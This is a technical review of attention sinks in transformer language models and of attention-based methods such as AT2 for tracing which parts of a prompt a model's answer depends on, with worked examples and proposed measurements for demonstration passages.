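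Sinks are common. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. These made up 97% of the heads in Mistral-7B and 88% in its chat version, and 92% in Llama-2-13B and 91% in its chat version. The passage study used models from both families.

The attention sink at the first token depends little on which token it is. When Gu and colleagues fed Mistral-7B random tokens, 75% of its heads still had a sink. The sink disappeared when they repeated a single token, because every copy ends up with the same internal vector as the first, so the attention spreads over all of them.

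The usual explanation for attention sinks is that the weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant to a head, and the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. Gu and colleagues have good evidence for this. They trained models of up to a billion parameters with a sigmoid in place of the softmax, so that each weight no longer depended on the others, and no sinks formed.

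Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that the first token in Llama-3.1-8B received an average of 0.708 of the attention but made only 0.142 of the contribution. Their table lists the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. The gap is similar but smaller in the 1-billion-parameter Llama, where the first token received 0.632 of the attention and made 0.243 of the contribution.

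### What sinks do for the model

Spare attention has to go somewhere, but that doesn't explain what the model gains from a sink. In one account, a sink lets an attention head switch off. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the special token that starts the text. That token has the shortest value vector in their example, so attending to it changes almost nothing.

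Barbero and colleagues also argue that sinks keep a model from mixing its tokens too much. Every attention step blends information from different positions, and in a deep model with a long prompt the vectors could become too alike to be useful. If so, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks, and they do. The share of heads that gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version. Small models the researchers trained on texts of only 128 tokens had almost no sinks.

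Their most direct evidence is weaker. They changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through Gemma's other vectors when they removed the start token. But removing that token can break a model. When they did this to a small model that had always seen a start token in training, its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spreading in Gemma may come from similar damage.

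Cunningham and Muça Cirone think that sinks, besides absorbing attention, partly cancel the combined effect of many small, meaningless weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vectors of tokens other than the first have cosines of about 0.2 with one another, so these weights would add up to a push in a shared direction. The value vector of the first token, the sink, points slightly away from the others, with an average cosine of about −0.2.

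The example with three tokens shows how. Keep the question and passage tokens in their ratio of two to one, so that their average value is 2.33, and let $\alpha$ be the weight on the first token. The output is then

$$-0.1\,\alpha + 2.33\,(1-\alpha)$$

This is zero when $\alpha$ is about 0.96 and −0.1 when $\alpha$ is 1, so the head's output is closest to zero when it gives the sink most, but not all, of its attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the same pattern in real heads. They also shrank the first token's value vector towards zero, and the model's predictions got steadily worse. If the sink only absorbed spare attention, removing its small contribution should have made little difference.

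*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied image models and found two kinds of sink that look the same on an attention map. Some have value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, and setting those vectors to zero had little effect. Others have value vectors of normal length and send the same information to every position. In these models, every position can attend to every other, so a sink can collect information from the whole image and pass it on. The first token of a prompt in a left-to-right language model can't do this because it can't attend to later tokens.

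Researchers have proposed other explanations for sinks, and several may be true at once. One, listed in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), is that a sink adds a nearly constant vector to every token, whatever the input. Some types of model also need sinks less than others. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps, lose little when researchers mask their sinks.

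Sinks also make changes in attention hard to interpret. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined models that take images and text. When the researchers removed a sink in the image, the attention it had received went to the sink in the text rather than to the object in question, and the models' answers stayed nearly the same.

### The instruction's score in the passage study

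Sun and colleagues began their TriviaQA prompts with an instruction that starts "You are a helpful AI educational assistant". They do not say whether the instruction's last-layer score of 27.74 leaves out the first token, or whether it counts the start token that Mistral normally places before the text.

A single token can make a large difference to this score. Suppose, as before, that the scores are mean weights in units of one ten-thousandth, and that the component covers both blocks of instructions, roughly 120 tokens. The total weight on those tokens is about 0.33, a third of all attention in the last layer. The table shows how much of that total would be left for the other 119 tokens if the first one received part of it.

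| First token's share of attention | Mean score of the other instruction tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0 |
| 0.1 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 11.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 |

If the sink had a share of 0.3, which is modest, the rest of the instruction would score lower than the questions and answers in the demonstrations. Attention to the first token can't explain why rewording an instruction changes results, because that token's vector contains nothing about the words after it. Attention to "You", or to a start token, is the same whether the instruction goes on to ask for short answers or long ones.

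It is uncertain how much of the score comes from a sink, and the evidence from different layers conflicts. The instruction already scores 23.86 in the first layer, but sinks have usually not formed that early. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) shows that attention to the first token in Llama-2-7B stays low in the initial layers and jumps at around layer 2. A sink may not explain the last layer's score either, since Cunningham and Muça Cirone place the sinks of Llama-3.1-8B in layers 2 to 30 of its 32. Mistral may differ from both Llama models.

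A sink is most plausible at quarter depth, where the instruction has its highest score, 40.67, or about half of all attention. At half depth the instruction gets only about a quarter of all attention, which is surprisingly little if that includes a typical sink. This may be because the final position attends to the sink less than other positions do, or because the researchers left out the start token. Recomputing the scores without the first token would show whether a sink contributes to them.

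Leaving out the first token doesn't change how low the demonstration passages score relative to the question within a single head, because rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 multiplies them all by the same factor. Averaging over heads can shift the ratio somewhat, because rescaling raises the weights most in heads with strong sinks. Correcting for value vectors could raise or lower the ratio much more, but we can't tell which, because no one has published the length or direction of the passage tokens' value vectors in these prompts.

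### A corrected measurement

A corrected version of the study would add up contribution weights over each component $S$, for the position $t$ that produces the first answer token, in each layer:

$$C_S = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \in S} c^{(h)}_{tj}$$

Because the terms keep their signs, $C_S$ is the share of the layer's attention output that the component supplies. Hundreds of small contributions from the passage can therefore add up or cancel, which a mean attention weight cannot show. The totals sum to 1 in every layer, so dividing a component's total by its number of tokens would give its mean share of the output per token.

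The start token and the first word would need their own row, separate from the instruction. Separating them may not be enough, because *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found weaker sinks on other tokens across 11 model families. These sinks appeared mostly in the middle layers and sometimes lasted for only a few layers. A sink inside a passage would inflate the passage's attention score, so a researcher should look for tokens with large weights and small contributions in every component.

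The correction may change little. In the study of random walks on a hidden map, a similar correction, for size alone, did not change the result. For demonstration passages, the most useful test would compare real passages with random text of the same length, over many prompts instead of two. If both supplied the same share of the output in the same direction, the final position would probably be responding to the passage's place in the prompt and not to its content.

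Even then, $C_S$ covers only what the final position receives directly, and a large contribution to one layer may have no effect on the answer. To test whether the passage affects the answer, researchers could set its value vectors to zero, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone did with single tokens. Unlike masking, this removes the passage's content in a layer without shifting that layer's attention to other tokens.

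## Training attention weights to predict which text matters

A plain average over attention heads gives every head equal weight, whether it attends to the answer or to irrelevant text. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) ran models with parts of the text removed to learn how much weight each head should get. Their method, AT2, is the best evidence so far that attention weights can help identify the text a model relies on, though training it takes tens of thousands of such runs.

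### Learning from random removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 separately for each language model. The model responded to 2,000 prompts, most of which contained some text and a question or instruction about it. The researchers then made 32 versions of each prompt, in which each token of the supplied text had a 50% chance of being removed. They removed a token by masking it in every head and layer, so its information could not reach the response, even through other tokens. For each version, they recorded the probability the model gave to a sentence from its original response.

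Let $A_h(s)$ be the total attention that head $h$ gives to a piece of text $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response. AT2 scores that piece as

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{h} \theta_h\, A_h(s)$$

where the sum covers the heads of all layers and $\theta_h$ is the learned weight of head $h$. Let $v_s$ be 1 if $s$ stays in the prompt and 0 if it is missing. Adding up the scores of the pieces that remain gives a prediction for each version of the prompt. Training starts from equal weights, which amount to a plain average, and adjusts them to maximise

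$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}\left(\sum_s v_s\,\tau(s),\ \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the recorded probability, $n$ is the number of training prompts, and the correlation is computed over the 32 versions of prompt $i$. The log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, suit a linear prediction better than the probability does, because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1. Training has to find one number for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. After training, AT2 can score how much each part of the prompt mattered to a new response without removing any text.

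Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every $\theta_h$ would leave the objective unchanged. The scores therefore compare pieces of text within one prompt but don't show how large a drop removing each one would cause. A low score means that a passage matters less than other text in the prompt, but it may still have an effect.

### Why learned weights can succeed where an average fails

Suppose a model with two heads answers the museum question with "After a flood". The last column shows how much removing each sentence lowers the log-odds of this answer.

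| Sentence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum shut in 1998 after a flood. | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| It reopened two years later. | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |

The plain average puts the sentences in the wrong order because head 2 attends mostly to the one that matters less. Giving head 1 a weight of 1 and head 2 a weight of 0 produces scores of 0.3 and 0.1, the same three-to-one ratio as the falls. With only two heads and two sentences, some pair of weights will always fit, so the weights need to be tested on new prompts.

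Heads in real models differ in a similar way. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head in layer 19 concentrated on the three distances in its answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated text. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) relies on this difference to trace answers with a single head. In Vicuna, that head attends almost exclusively to the answer in the text.

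*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) adds causal evidence. The researchers inserted the titles of famous poems into unrelated biographies, then raised the attention to the title in 40 "retrieval heads", which they had identified as copying answers from the text. Three models reproduced the titles with 87 to 97% recall, compared with 4 to 16% when the researchers changed random heads instead.

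Contribution weights take each token's value vector into account, so they can correct for differences between tokens within a head, which a single weight per head can't do. The start token is usually the strongest sink, but it is only a small problem for AT2 because it isn't part of the supplied text.

### How well the predictions hold up

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on 400 examples from each of six datasets. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news articles and answered questions from supplied texts. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers tested whether AT2 could identify which parts of that reasoning influenced the final response.

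The evaluation of AT2 used two measures. One is how far the log-probability of the response falls when the five highest-scoring pieces of text are removed. The other is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. The evaluation compared AT2 with plain averaging, with gradients, and with a method that fits a separate linear model to each response using 32 to 256 removals. This last method takes a lot of computation but measures the effect of missing text directly.

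AT2 consistently beat plain averaging and gradients, and it performed about as well as making a substantial number of removals for each response. The paper shows these scores only in charts, without exact values. AT2 did well even for Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did quite poorly. Weights trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as weights trained on the task itself.

Both measures favour AT2 somewhat because they test the effect of removing text, which AT2 is trained on and attention and gradients are not. But someone asking which text a model depends on wants to know that effect. The gradient comparison is less informative because it added up absolute values, so it could not separate text that supports a response from text that works against it. A better gradient method might have performed better.

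Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten prompts. Answering each HotpotQA question requires two of the supplied passages, and most of the others are distractions. Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the answers, and did so more than selecting passages with plain averaging or with 32 removals per response. The discarded passages must have had some influence as a group despite their low scores, because deleting them improved the answers.

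### What the scores miss

AT2 adds up a separate effect for each piece of text, so it misses interactions between them, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two sentences both state that a flood closed the museum. Either is enough for the answer, and removing both lowers the answer's log-odds by 4. Removing just one from the full prompt changes nothing. But in the random versions, the other sentence is missing half the time, so the best linear fit gives each sentence an effect of 2. This estimate is better than concluding that neither sentence matters, but it wrongly predicts a fall of 2 when only one is missing.

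Another limit of AT2 is that it may credit text that supported a word the model did not write. Attention helps the model assign probabilities to all the possible next words, but the model writes only one. In the paper's example, a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 will probably attend to text relevant to both.

The indirect route is a bigger problem for demonstration passages. The training data include indirect effects because the masks hide removed text from every later token, but AT2 predicts those effects only from the response's attention to the text. If a passage influences the answer mainly through its question, AT2 can detect this only if some head's attention to the passage happens to rise and fall with that influence.

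### Getting the attention weights

Fast attention code such as FlashAttention never stores the full table of weights, but researchers can save each layer's vectors and recompute only the rows they need. The row for a single position in a 2,000-token prompt contains only about a thousandth of the table's nonzero weights. Sun and colleagues used just two prompts per task to save memory. They also measured attention between parts of the prompt, which needs more rows, but recomputing rows would have let them use many more prompts when measuring attention for the first generated token alone.

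Even with recomputation, AT2 took less than half as long as one forward pass (a single run of the model over the text) for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. It took less than an eighth as long as a backward pass, which gradient methods need. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes, the same number needed to analyse 2,000 responses with 32 removals each, so AT2 saves time only when analysing more than about 2,000 responses. Its package page on PyPI, a repository of Python software, offers trained head weights for a few popular models.

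None of this helps with commercial models whose internals are secret. An open model can process the same conversation instead, but this gives the open model's attention weights, and the commercial model may have relied on different text when it generated the response.

### Methods that use other signals

Kahardipraja and colleagues compared learned weights on attention with AttnLRP, a method that passes credit backwards from the output through every step of the model. They used texts that contradict common knowledge, such as one describing the boxer Mike Tyson as a firefighter, so the model had to take its answer from the text. Their learned score multiplies each retrieval head's attention by a trained weight and by how strongly the head's output favours the answer word. The table shows how often each method found the source of the answer in the text.

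| Model | Learned weights on attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84% | 96% |

Attention came close in two of the three models and needed no backward pass. The score includes the answer word, so it also does not give credit for words the model did not write. However, it is easier to find a word the model copied than to tell whether a demonstration passage shaped an answer that shares none of its words.

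The choice of heads also matters. Removing 20 heads that Kahardipraja and colleagues selected with AttnLRP harmed Llama's answers about as much as removing 100 heads that an earlier method selected by attention. Translation also needed a different set of heads from those that represented the question in question answering. Head weights trained on ordinary question answering might therefore fail on prompts with demonstrations.

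Other recent methods do without attention weights:

| Method | What it measures | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian Scopes | How sensitive a chosen word, the whole distribution or the model's confidence is to each token | Two of its versions beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings |
| Probabilistic attribution | How much more likely the response is with the actual token than with that token unknown | Case studies of 8 models on 7 prompts |
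| CAGE | Influence on the response, including influence through words the model has already written | Average gains of up to 40% in faithfulness |

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the "cat" and "dog" problem by letting a researcher choose whether to explain one word or the whole distribution. Each score needs one backward pass. The paper's faithfulness tests removed tokens, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests did.

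*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output probabilities. It averages over all the tokens that could have stood in a given place, weighting each by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. This avoids the odd text that other methods can create by deleting a token. But it would be hard to apply to a whole passage, because the average would have to cover every possible passage of that length.

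Walker and Ewetz designed CAGE for long responses, in which early sentences influence later ones (*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, 2025). They did not compare it with AT2. CAGE would add little on TriviaQA's short answers, and it doesn't trace a passage's influence through its own question, because it follows influence only through words the model has written.

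In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) criticize most methods for relying on linear approximations. Their method adds second derivatives, which describe how the effect of one change depends on another, so it could in principle detect some of the interactions that AT2 misses.

Text can influence a response even when the model could have answered without it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that, on Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, attribution scores were no better than chance at showing whether the model needed the text, with an AUC of about 0.5. Models do contain this information, however. Kahardipraja and colleagues trained a classifier on the outputs of retrieval heads, and it distinguished answers taken from the text from those recalled from memory with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98. The distinction matters for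 TriviaQA, where models can answer many of the questions from memory.

### A direct comparison with plain averaging

Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, found almost no difference between AT2 and plain averaging. They tested both methods on conversations in which an assistant calls tools, for example to cancel a flight. The task was to trace a phrase in one of the assistant's messages back to the earlier messages it came from, then to the messages those came from, and so on.

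The researchers ran each method once over the whole conversation, then again message by message, tracing each source back to its own sources. The table gives F1 scores for the links between messages, averaged over four models. ConFETTI and TauBench are the two collections of conversations. AttnTrace, another attention-based method, repeats its measurement on 30 random samples of the text.

| Method | ConFETTI, one pass | ConFETTI, traced back | TauBench, one pass | TauBench, traced back |
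|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 38.4 | 70.3 | 18.8 | 52.5 |
| AT2 | 40.2 | 72.4 | 18.1 | 54.5 |
| AttnTrace | 24.5 | 42.5 | 11.9 | 20.8 |

Tracing back improved the scores far more than learned head weights did. AT2 had a small average advantage on TauBench, but the results differed widely between models. With tracing, AT2 scored 7.8 points higher than plain averaging for Qwen2.5-7B but 12.2 points lower for Llama-3.1-8B.

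Tang and colleagues measured something different from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't conflict. In Tang and colleagues' benchmark, other language models labeled which earlier messages a phrase came from, and people checked a sample. A method scores well if it finds messages that contain the right information, whether or not the model used them. On TauBench, the four models were also given conversations that GPT-4.1 had produced. Even ContextCite, a method based on 64 actual removals for each response, scored 65.1 to 67.0 on ConFETTI with tracing, while plain averaging scored 65.7 to 73.0.

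Tracing back could still help with demonstrations. A single pass often stopped at a recent message that restated the information and missed its original source. On TauBench, tracing raised the share of original sources found by AT2 and plain averaging from 18% to 87%. If a demonstration question has absorbed information from its passage, a single pass could likewise stop at the question and miss the passage. Tracing attention from the answer to the demonstration question, and then to the passage, might find the passage.

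### Applying the method to demonstration passages

No one appears to have trained AT2 on prompts with demonstrations. The six test datasets supplied articles, passages or the model's own reasoning, but no solved examples with their own reading passages.

For demonstration passages, AT2 would estimate how much each passage affects the probability of the answer the model gave. Sun and colleagues instead measured whether real passages make answers more accurate on TriviaQA. A passage could strongly influence an answer and make it worse, or change its wording without changing whether it is correct.

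This estimate may not require attention. A prompt with four demonstrations has only 15 components: four passages, four questions, four answers, the instruction, and the query's passage and question. Researchers could remove random combinations of these and fit a linear model for each prompt. With 64 removals for each of the 200 TriviaQA questions, this would take 12,800 forward passes, a fifth of the compute used to train AT2. They should replace removed passages with random text of equal length rather than mask them, because the long-context Llama needed some text in the passage slot.

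To test the attention scores, researchers could then use the same data to train head weights to predict the effect of each replacement, and check the predictions on new prompts. If the learned weights predicted these effects well and the plain average did not, the attention scores would contain information about the passages that was hidden in Sun and colleagues' averages. If replacements had clear effects that no set of head weights could predict, the passages would probably be influencing the answers through other tokens. If replacing the passages had no measurable effect on the answers, there would be no effects to train the head weights on.
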